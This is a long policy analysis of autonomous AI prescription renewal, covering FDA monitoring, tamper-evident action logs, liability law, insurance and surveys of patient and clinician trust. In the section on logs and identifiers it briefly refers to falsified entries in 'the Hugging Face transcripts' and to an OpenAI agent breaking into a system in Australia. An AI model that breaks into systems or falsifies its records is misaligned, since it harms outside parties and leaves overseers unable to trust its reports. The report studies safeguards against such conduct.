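The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a system is released in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For monitoring, it mentions repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for gradual changes in performance. The merit of this approach depends on how many patients a fault can affect before anyone finds it.

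Suppose the lisinopril program handles 10,000 requests a month, 5% of them unsafe. It normally misses 2% of the unsafe requests, so it sends 10 dangerous renewals a month. After a bad update, it misses 20% of them and sends 100 a month. As before, suppose that 1 dangerous renewal in 20 seriously harms someone and that the company hears of 1 serious harm in 10.

| Form of monitoring | Normal result | Result after the bad update | Dangerous renewals before the first result |
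|---|---|---|---|
| 150 planted unsafe requests every night | 3 missed | 30 missed | About 3 |
| Doctors review 10% each month and catch 60% of errors | 0 or 1 found | About 6 found | About 100 |
| Reports of serious harm | 1 every 20 months | 1 every 2 months | About 200 |

The nightly test is by far the fastest, and it takes little work because the company already knows the right answers. But it can only find faults in the software. If the update were harmless and the patients became older and sicker, the same 150 requests would give the same results every night. Only someone looking at current patients would notice the change. A company needs both kinds of monitoring, and shouldn't rely on injury reports for either.

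In December 2025 the American Hospital Association urged the FDA to improve those reports so that they capture faults peculiar to AI, such as unstable algorithms and differences between training data and real patients, according to 24x7. Incident reporting works well when an infusion pump breaks, because a nurse can see that it has stopped, but less well when nobody connects a bad prescription renewal with a later illness.

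People disagree about who should be responsible for monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups told the FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for the software itself, since few clinics could write and run a nightly test.

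But developers know much less about conditions in each clinic. Keith Dreyer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham said in 2024 that it had 2,000 scanners and "none of them are the same", according to MedTech Dive. A developer that has tested its software on a few scanners can't be sure it will work on the rest. It would be reasonable for the developer to test every version, for the clinic to check results in its own patients, and for each to have a duty to tell the other about problems. The American Medical Association asked the FDA at the time for continuing validation of AI tools, and its October 2026 proposals call for "risk-based oversight" of generative AI.

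Device makers have resisted a general duty to monitor their products. The trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality regulations already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance, and that duplicative new requirements could harm safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reports. This is a reasonable objection for low-risk products, since testing a program that tidies appointment notes every night would waste money. The argument is weaker for a program that prescribes, because general quality rules leave the company considerable freedom to decide what to measure and how often.

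### Logs, identifiers and version records

Outsiders can only check what a program did if it leaves records they can trust. An action log would record each renewal, with the time, the information the program had, what it decided and whether a person approved. The log should be kept on a separate system where the program can add entries but cannot change them. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an entry, the codes after it no longer match, and an auditor who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the change. These precautions matter because records can be falsified, as entries in the Hugging Face transcripts were.

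Even an unaltered log omits any information about the patient that the program never received, so an auditor would have to compare the log with her later medical records.

Version records show which model, instructions, drug list and limits were in use at a given time. They make it easier to repair the damage after a bad update. If the company knew that the faulty version ran for 14 days in a 30-day month, it could contact the patients whose requests that version handled, about 4,700 requests in all. Without that record, it would have to contact everyone or guess who was affected.

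An agent identifier shows people and computers which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. A pharmacist who receives a strange order could see that software sent it, look up what the software was allowed to prescribe, and call the company responsible. To prevent forgery, the company can sign each order with a secret digital key, and the pharmacy's computer can check the signature. Identifiers are less useful against an agent that breaks into a system, as OpenAI's did in Australia, because it may not show its identifier. A website could still refuse sensitive requests from any program without an identifier.

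Of these supports, only limits on permissions can prevent harm directly. A pharmacy's computer could reject any order from the program for a drug other than lisinopril, regardless of the model's output. The log would record the rejected order, providing an early warning without harm to any patient.

The European Union's AI Act would make several of these records compulsory. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device. The maker would then have to keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed these duties, so makers currently follow its older medical device rules. Under those rules, private organisations called notified bodies assess the riskier devices. The makers choose and pay these bodies, though public authorities supervise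 them. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, is still working out what evidence to require, partly through a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock.

### What checking costs

Developers reply that these checks can keep good products from patients. "Premarket evidence can bankrupt companies before they get to market," Innolitics writes. The cost of a trial is largely fixed, so it burdens small companies most. A $2 million study would add $20 to the cost of each renewal for a company that handled 100,000 of them, but $2,000 for one that handled 1,000. Innolitics also argues that a trial tests one version on one group of patients months before launch, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted.

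Innolitics sells this kind of work and has campaigned since 2024 for the FDA to move the burden of evidence from before release to after it, so it is not neutral. Innolitics is right that monitoring will find some faults that no trial would. But collecting the evidence after release also shifts risk from investors to the first patients, who may not know they are part of the test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents device makers and model suppliers, among others. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is more cautious, warning that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay access and discourage investment.

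The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency should be careful about combining the requests that suit industry best. If it accepted both Innolitics' case for less evidence before release and AdvaMed's case against universal monitoring afterward, patients could end up without either protection.

Some of the cost is avoidable. A common examination, which Innolitics says the FDA is considering, would spare each company from designing its own and let hospitals compare products. Running a program on current requests while hiding its answers also costs much less than a trial and poses almost no risk to patients. These checks would probably be enough for the lisinopril program to start work with doctors approving each order.

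If an AI program renews prescriptions on its own, a missed kidney problem may take months to appear, and by then the program could have renewed tens of thousands of prescriptions. If the FDA accepts more uncertainty for such a program, it could limit the number of patients until their blood test results are in.

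## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

Even a well-tested renewal program will eventually injure somebody. Suppose the 60-year-old woman who takes lisinopril has failing kidneys and doesn't know it. The program renews her prescription, her potassium rises, and her heart stops. She survives, but she can no longer live alone.

A small company developed the program, and a clinic offered it to her. A doctor at the clinic reviews a tenth of the renewals each month, but he didn't review hers. The company and the clinic both have liability insurance. In most American states she can't sue the insurers directly, and they pay only what their customers legally owe her, so she needs a successful claim against someone they insure.

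### What she would have to prove

| Claim | What she must prove | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone who owed her reasonable care didn't take it, and this injured her | The doctor never saw her case, and the company and clinic followed normal practice |
| Product liability | The program was defective, and the defect injured her | The court doesn't regard software as a product, or she can't describe a safer design |
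| Strict liability for AI decisions | The renewal injured her | She can't show that the drug stopped her heart |

American law has no general rule of strict liability for AI decisions, so a legislature would probably have to create one. The other two claims already exist.

The supervising doctor probably wasn't negligent. He checked the share of renewals he was supposed to check, and nothing drew his attention to hers. Her claim against him would be stronger if he had seen similar mistakes in earlier samples and done nothing. If he had approved her renewal beforehand, he would be the easiest person to sue, even if the software's notes gave him no reason to refuse.

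The clinic had to take reasonable care in choosing the program and watching its results. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a technology company's blog post, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of the patients with sepsis in an outside test. A hospital that saw such a result and changed nothing would be much harder to defend than a clinic whose program had an excellent record until this case.

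She could argue that a careful developer would have required a recent blood test. The developer could reply that Utah lets patients decline one, and that doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills with little review. Courts often judge medical care by what competent practitioners normally do, so the developer could cite doctors' usual haste in its defence.

Product liability helps an injured patient most when a manufacturing error makes one item worse than its design, because the maker is then liable however careful it was. All copies of a program are alike, so the patient would have to challenge the design or the warnings. In many states she would need to describe a reasonable alternative, such as a program that requires a potassium result, and show that it would have protected her, which is close to proving negligence.

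Courts have also not resolved whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies over her son's suicide, but the parties settled in January 2026 without an appeals court ruling. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* suggests that *Raine v. OpenAI*, another case about a teenager's suicide, may help clarify what developers are responsible for.

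*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A company whose program renews prescriptions by itself could hardly rely on such a clause, since no doctor makes the final decision. Greater autonomy may therefore make developers easier to sue.

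FDA approval can make it harder for a patient to get redress. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the maker of a device that has passed the agency's most demanding review is largely immune from claims under state law that the device should have been safer. Most devices that the FDA clears because they resemble older ones don't carry this protection. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from an organisation that arranges insurance for nurses, lists this immunity among the factors that determine whether a patient gets redress.

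### Proving the cause

Under strict liability, she would not have to prove that the design was careless, but she would still have to prove that the drug caused her injury. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients with kidneys like hers, 4 would have a cardiac arrest within a year without lisinopril and 7 would have one with it. The drug caused three of the seven arrests, but nobody can tell which three. The chance that it caused hers is 3 in 7, or 43%. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so all seven patients would lose if they had only these statistics.

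If nine patients had arrests with the drug, the chance that it caused any one of them would be 5 in 9, or 56%. All nine could then win, including the four whom the drug didn't harm. Evidence about her own case, such as a blood test from just before the renewal, might show whether the drug caused her arrest, but she is suing partly because nobody did that test.

Most of the remaining evidence belongs to the company. She needs the log of her renewal, the version of the program that handled it and the company's test results. According to Cognizant, the EU's AI Act would require clinics that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. If her heart stopped four months after the renewal and she found a lawyer three months later, a clinic that kept logs for only six months could already have deleted the log of her renewal.

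The mistake might also have begun in another developer's software. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that in August 2024 Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, announced an AI scribe for its clinicians that summarises their conversations with patients. If such a scribe left a kidney problem out of her record and the renewal program relied on that record, each developer could blame the other.

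### Europe's directive and America's bills

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with several of these problems. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and Cognizant notes that companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers. The injured person must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or its link to the injury if the injured person shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

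Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control, which matters for a program that changes several times a year. They have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Makers of language models will probably use this defence often, since even they can't fully explain how their models behave.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. If a country is late, a patient generally can't invoke the directive against a private company and has to use the older law. A patient suing a doctor or clinic may also have to use national negligence law, because the directive mainly concerns manufacturers and sellers.

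Two 2025 US Senate bills would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish certain information about those products. Protecting developers in exchange for disclosure makes some sense when a doctor can judge the software's advice, but much less for our patient, whose renewal no doctor saw.

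### The AMA's division of responsibility

In its liability brief of 29 October 2026, the AMA proposes assigning responsibility according to each party's "authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm" (quoted by Nonalgorithmic). Developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when they can't control much of how it is developed and used.

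In our case, this rule would rightly spare the doctor who never saw the renewal and put most of the responsibility on the developer. It also deals well with the moral crumple zone, because a reviewer with little information and no time would bear little of the blame. The AMA has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the experiments on human review support it.

Dividing responsibility fairly among defendants can still leave the patient without full compensation. Suppose her losses are $1 million and a jury assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the clinic and 10% to the doctor. If the developer is bankrupt and uninsured, some states would let her collect the whole sum from the clinic. Others would make each party pay only its own share, so she would get $400,000. Contracts can shift the cost again through indemnification clauses, which determine who reimburses whom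 after a claim. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief criticizes these clauses in vendors' contracts.

On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy that goes further. The AMA will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak. It also wants to protect physicians when a product they use as intended injures someone, Bettelheim reports. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular AI product would be responsible for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

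Sermo points out that a court might fault a doctor for following bad advice from an AI or ignoring a good warning. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) adds that the standard of care, meaning what courts expect of a competent doctor, may come to include AI. This uncertainty can also keep useful tools out of clinics. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, warn that fear of liability can make health organisations too conservative, although older decision-support software gave them important opportunities to prevent errors and malpractice claims.

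Legal protection for doctors who refuse AI advice should depend on why they refused it. A doctor who overrides a program because the patient has told him something missing from its data deserves protection. If he dismisses a correct warning about the patient's potassium without reading it, he has been careless, and a law that protected him anyway would remove one of his reasons to read the next warning.

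Protecting doctors from liability when they use a product as intended is also risky if the protection takes effect before anyone else is clearly liable. If Alabama had such a law and its courts continued to accept the developer's licensing agreement, a patient with a good case could have no one to sue. Legislators could avoid this by protecting a doctor only when an insured company has accepted liability for the same decision.

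### What insurers will cover

Insurance helps our patient only if the policy covers AI. Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers its AI system. But since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude claims arising from generative AI from general business policies, using standard wording from the data company Verisk. A clinic could assume that its ordinary policy covers the software and learn otherwise after an injury. NSO advises health organisations to negotiate with developers for indemnification, adequate insurance and a promise not to rely on disclaimers in the developers' terms of use.

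Insurers have reason to be wary because they can't work out what to charge from a short record. Suppose a serious injury costs $1 million on average. If 1 patient in 10,000 suffers one, the insurer needs $100 per patient to cover claims. But a company that has treated 1,250 patients, the number in Doctronic's first two phases, without a serious injury can rule out only rates above 0.24%. At that rate, the insurer would need $2,400 per patient.

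The insurer also can't rely on claims staying steady from month to month, because every copy of a program might make the same mistake at once, which doctors rarely do. It could cap its total payout to protect itself, but that would leave patients without full compensation in the month when the most injuries occur. A government could cover claims above the cap in return for a fee and access to the program's test results.

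### Explanation, compensation, discipline and correction

Besides money, our patient might want to know why the program renewed her prescription, to see someone punished for carelessness, and to be sure that the same thing won't happen to the next patient. The table shows how far three common arrangements provide each of these.

| | Company's licence | Insurance policy | Named doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
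| Explanation | Yes, if the licence requires logs and disclosure | Little, since the insurer investigates for itself | Only for decisions the doctor saw |
| Compensation | Only if the licence requires insurance or reserves | Yes, up to the policy's limit | Through the doctor's own insurance, if he was at fault |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension or loss of the licence | Higher premiums | Action by the medical board |
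| Correction | The state can require a repair to every copy | The insurer can refuse cover until the company makes repairs | The doctor can stop using the program but can't repair it |

Explanation is the hardest of these to get from software, because a language model's stated reasons may leave out what decided the case. The company could give her a better explanation by rerunning the same version of the program with a high potassium result added to her record. If the program then refused the renewal, she would know that the missing test mattered.

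Nonalgorithmic's essay argues that a board can examine, discipline and question a doctor, whereas a licensed company can only pay fines or lose its licence. This is partly right, because taking away a doctor's livelihood is a personal punishment, while a large company might treat a fine as a cost of business. But punishing a doctor does not repair a program that is still renewing prescriptions in 50 other clinics, so the power to correct the software matters more for later patients.

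Medical boards have little of that power, since their authority is mainly over the people they license. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, made human accountability one of six themes in its guidance on AI (FSMB, 2024). Systems that act alone are now putting that approach under pressure. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI in medical practice, as states propose more regulatory sandboxes. In July, eleven organisations urged the federation to press boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until someone had reviewed their legality, safety and accountability (Public Citizen, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2026).

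On 12 November 2026, the AMA and the federation released a joint report based on a forum they had held. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists the report's priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The report can't change what boards may do, so states that want a public body to discipline AI companies or order repairs to their software will have to give it that authority by law.

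### When an agent acts for a firm

An AI agent that pays a clinic's suppliers raises the question of who is liable for its mistakes, which employment law largely settles for people. If a bookkeeper carelessly sends a patient's refund to a fraudster, her employer still owes the patient the money, even if it hired and trained her well.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, doesn't count a computer program as a legal agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, which stops a firm from blaming its software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800. Since January 2026,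 California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Contracts are fairly simple under this approach, because most states have a statute that lets software make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. Accidents are harder, because an employer is liable for its bookkeeper's carelessness, but the law doesn't treat a program as capable of carelessness. If the program sends the refund to the fraudster, the patient may have to show that the firm itself was careless in choosing or supervising the program. She could lose a claim that she would have won if a person had made the same mistake.

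A legislature could close this gap by holding the firm liable if a careful bookkeeper would not have made the payment. The Cicero Institute's model act does something similar for medicine by making the licensed company owe the patient a professional duty.

Outsiders such as Hugging Face have no contract with the firm whose agent harms them, so they depend even more on these rules. To win a negligence claim against OpenAI, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The warning signs in May would help, because they suggest OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents would reach the internet. Laws against hacking would probably help less, since they usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack.

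### Whether AI should be a legal person

Some people have proposed making AI systems legal persons, so that an injured party could sue the system itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The best argument for this is that when five companies have contributed to an agent and none was clearly at fault, a victim could claim against a fund held in the agent's name without working out which company to blame. Corporations are already legal persons without having minds, so lacking a mind wouldn't rule out legal personhood for an AI system.

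An AI system that was made a legal person would own only what somebody gave it. A company could put $50,000 in an agent's account and give it work that might cause $2 million of damage. The victim would then get only $50,000, and the company would be better protected than before. Lawmakers could require a larger fund or insurance, but they can require the same of the company without making its software a legal person.

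Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. Utah's law is compatible with the state's prescribing pilots, because permission to renew a prescription doesn't give the software any assets, duties or standing in court. The Cicero Institute's bill also avoids granting AI personhood, by licensing a company, which is already a legal person. For now the case against AI personhood is stronger, because compulsory insurance and clear liability for companies would give victims nearly everything they could gain from it.

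### Strict liability or a cap on damages

Supporters of strict liability think companies will take more care if they have to pay for every injury. Supporters of caps, which limit the damages a court can award, worry that unpredictable awards will drive useful products off the market. The Cicero bill includes a cap for new companies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and seriously injures 10 patients. Each injured patient loses $400,000 in medical costs and earnings and deserves another $600,000 for pain. A blood test for every patient would cost the company $2 million and prevent 9 of the 10 injuries. Suppose also that 3 in 10 injured patients could prove negligence and that, if the law caps damages for pain, the cap is $250,000.

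| Rule | Patients who receive money | Payment to each | What the company saves by testing | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $9 million | Yes |
| Strict liability with a cap | 10 in 10 | $650,000 | $5.9 million | Yes |
| Negligence | 3 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $2.7 million | Yes |
| Negligence with a cap | 3 in 10 | $650,000 | $1.8 million | No |

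Testing costs $2 million and prevents $9 million of harm, so the company ought to do it. Skipping the tests is cheaper for the company only when a negligence rule is combined with a cap. Under strict liability, a cap weakens the company's incentives less, and it would still make the largest awards more predictable for insurers.

Caps also affect who can find a lawyer. NSO's presentation lists the severity of the harm and the patient's attractiveness to lawyers among the factors that decide redress. If our patient had retired and her financial losses were only $50,000, the cap would reduce her award from $650,000 to $300,000. A lawyer who took a third would get $100,000, and would lose money if preparing the case cost $120,000. The cap would then leave her with nothing, although the law entitled her to $300,000.

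Strict liability has a serious drawback if it applies only to AI, because it could keep a safer service from patients who need it. Supporters of "better than today" fear this outcome. Suppose doctors handling the same 100,000 renewals would injure 20 patients and pay the 6 who could prove negligence. The AI company would injure only 10 but would have to pay all of them, so its costs would be higher.

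One way to avoid this is to compensate patients whether a person or a program injured them. New Zealand has a public scheme that pays for many treatment injuries without proof of fault, and the United States has a fund for vaccine injuries financed by a tax on each dose. In this example, a similar fund would need about $100 per renewal without blood tests and $10 with them. The government could charge each company according to its injury rate, so companies that tested their patients would pay less.

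All these calculations assume that injured patients connect their injuries with the renewal. If only 1 in 10 does, testing saves the company just $0.9 million even under strict liability, so the company has no financial reason to test. A clinic could help by marking each prescription that software renewed, so that a doctor treating a cardiac arrest in another hospital would know whom to ask.

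## What patients and clinicians would accept

Marking prescriptions that software renewed would also tell patients how they were renewed, which most Americans want to know. In June 2026, 64% of 3,488 adults said a healthcare provider should tell them if AI is used to order a prescription refill, and 81% said so for a diagnosis, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026). Patients who want to be told may still accept the use of AI. People's stated trust in medical AI, their choices in experiments and their behaviour at home don't always match.

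### What people say and what they do

Many Americans already ask chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults in the same June survey said they used a chatbot for at least one health reason, and 25% said they used one to work out what was causing their symptoms. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May and found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

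How many people trust AI health information depends on how the pollster asks. KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults and found that 69% of those who had used AI for their physical health in the past year trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports on a West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, which asked about accuracy. In that survey, 33% of recent users trusted AI, and 4% trusted it strongly. Another 33% chose "neither trust nor distrust", and adding them brings the total to 66%, close to KFF's figure. Pew asked a stricter question in October 2025, and 18% of users called the chatbots extremely or very accurate, according to Healthcare Dive.

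Some people rely on these answers without trusting them much. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days, more than three times the share who strongly trusted it. Raynes and Maese estimate that this represents 14 million adults, which looks high, since 14% of the quarter of adults who had ever used AI for health would be about 9 million. Nobody knows how many of the skipped visits were necessary. In KFF's earlier poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

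Use of chatbots has grown, but openness to AI in medical care has fallen. In an SSRS poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University in January 2026, 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. Control may explain why openness hasn't risen with chatbot use. People who use a chatbot decide when to ask it something and whether to follow its advice, but 53% of adults told Pew that they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 46% didn't know whether one ever had. More say was wanted by 63%, while 21% were comfortable with what they had.

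Doctors have a reason not to disclose their use of AI to patients. TechTarget's *Physician AI use damages patient trust, perceived competence* describes an experiment in which 1,276 American adults rated physicians who used AI as less competent and less trustworthy. A doctor who discloses would therefore lose some of her patients' confidence, even though patients say they want to know. This is an argument for requiring every doctor to disclose.

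### The Michigan choice experiment

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, had people choose between medical visits, because people can say they trust or distrust AI without giving anything up. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In each visit, a booth photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, which differed at random in six features, and picked one visit from each pair.

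| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
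| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 points |

Performance mattered more to participants than a human in the loop, according to Wadley in *The algorithm will see you now?*, a university news story. This is true across the full range of performance, from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist, but a health system is unlikely to buy an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. Improving an AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 for having a clinician present. If the effects add up, people would on average prefer an AI as good as a general practitioner with a clinician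 present to one better than a specialist without a clinician.

Every visit on offer involved AI, so the study can't show how many people would have preferred a doctor alone. It also provides little evidence about decisions riskier than those about a rash. Nicholson Price, one of its authors, warns that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will have the time, training or skill to oversee AI during each visit. Participants knew only that a clinician was present, and her presence might reassure them just as much even if she rarely caught a mistake.

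The same problem affects formal oversight. A certificate from the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group, raised acceptance as much as FDA approval did, although participants knew nothing about how either organisation had tested the AI. In another experiment, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a label that mentioned regulatory approval raised the odds that people would intend to use an AI device by 73% and cut the odds that they would seek a second opinion by 37%. Skipping the second opinion would save people some trouble if the regulator's tests were good, but would remove a useful check if the tests were poor.

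Participants in the Michigan study also objected no more to an AI trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy people than to one whose training data was not described. They may have assumed that the undescribed data was just as biased, or not seen why the bias mattered for a rash, even though rashes can look different on dark skin. Either way, disclosing a bias may do little to steer the patients it affects towards a better system.

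### Blame after an injury

People's attitudes may change once AI has hurt someone. In research by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), described by Cambridge Judge Business School, people held a hospital more responsible for a patient's injury, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when AI was involved than when a human doctor alone made the error. In a companion study that varied how the doctor and the AI worked together, people blamed the hospital less and were less likely to complain when the doctor had used the AI's input in her own assessment than when she had played a smaller part.

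People can tell a researcher they would sue without having to do it, so these results are better evidence about blame than about lawsuits. Still, they give hospitals a financial reason to keep doctors visibly involved, whether or not the doctors improve the decisions. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is reasonable if the process is collaborative, but a clinic would mislead patients by saying so if its doctor reads only a tenth of the renewals, after they have been issued.

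Distrust can also make the AI less accurate. Reis and colleagues (2026) found that people who believed they were writing to an AI described their symptoms less well than people who believed they were writing to a doctor.

### How many mistakes people would tolerate

People seem to allow AI fewer mistakes than doctors. After an AI system misclassified a patient's knee arthritis at a Copenhagen hospital, Lenskjold and colleagues (2023) asked staff in the radiology department what error rate they would accept. The average answer was 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. By that standard, the staff would accept a radiologist who got 113 images in 1,000 wrong but reject software that got 90 wrong, leaving patients with 23 more errors.

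The accuracy people require of AI ranges from modest to impossible. Some respondents to a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, wanted AI to be 100% accurate before anyone used it clinically. One participant in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, a small interview study, said she probably wouldn't trust it below 75%. Several other participants asked what a false alarm or a missed case would lead to. Asking about consequences is better than setting a threshold, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how serious the errors are.

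Some of this double standard is reasonable. A fault in software can affect every copy, and colleagues who have learned a radiologist's weak points may not know the software's. Patients also worry about who would be responsible for an error. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of earlier research, found that they were unsure whether it would be the developer, the hospital or the provider. These are reasons to ask somewhat more of AI, though not perfection, at least until its faults are better understood and the law is clearer.

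### The Clinician's Veto

Clinicians are more reluctant than patients seem to be. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American prescribers, three quarters of them physicians and most from a single university-associated hospital system. At most about 5% supported letting AI write new prescriptions or refill high-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, support reached 23.5% when the patient's health was uncomplicated and 14% when it was complex. Respondents were reluctant even though 86% already used AI in their work. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that the polarising topic may have attracted opponents to the survey.

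The survey then described software that stops and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. Two thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not permit AI to prescribe without such a mechanism. They also cared whether the confidence was calibrated, meaning that the software is right about 99 times in 100 when it reports 99% confidence. On a five-point scale comparing patient safety with that of software that never passes cases to a clinician, they rated software with calibrated confidence at 3.71 and software without it at 2.06. They therefore seem to have thought a mechanism based on unreliable confidence was worse than none. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the level at which the software must stop.

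Clinicians wanted different help depending on why the software's output was uncertain. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71% wanted to see the options side by side. When the software had data on too few similar patients, that share fell to 37%, and 47% wanted no recommendation. That last preference fits the evidence on automation bias, because withholding the advice prevents it from misleading the clinician.

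LaRocco and colleagues argue that software meeting their conditions would resemble a heavily supervised tool more than an autonomous agent. I think this overstates the case. Doctronic's software referred 28% of requests to a doctor, and if it sent the other 72% by itself, it would act autonomously for most patients. But calibrated confidence wouldn't protect the woman whose kidneys are failing without symptoms, because nothing she tells the software would lower its confidence.

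The survey's final scenarios concerned blame when an AI agent issues a new prescription and the patient has a serious reaction. In two versions the agent acts alone, and in the other two it reports high or low confidence and a clinician agrees with it. In every version, respondents assigned more responsibility to organisations, such as the developer and the health system, than to individuals. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed anyway. LaRocco and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians will accept liability if the software reports its uncertainty. But respondents rated the clinician only 0.16 points more responsible, on a scale from 0 to 5, when the agent reported low rather than high confidence, and it is easier to blame a hypothetical colleague than to accept being sued. Liability was the overriding concern in the written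 comments. One clinician wrote that if clinicians were held responsible at all, "I would never want to use AI".

Junior doctors in Sydney placed more of the blame on their own profession. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% held the clinician solely responsible for an adverse event in which AI was used, and 48% held the clinician partly responsible. Nobody blamed the developer alone. They may have pictured a doctor using AI as a tool, whereas LaRocco and colleagues asked about software that prescribes by itself.

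### Trust in wrong advice

Patients can choose the more accurate AI only if they can recognise accuracy, and there is good reason to doubt that they can. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), an MIT-led team of Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors wrote some and a language model wrote the rest, which physicians sorted into accurate and inaccurate. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' and said they would be likely to follow them.

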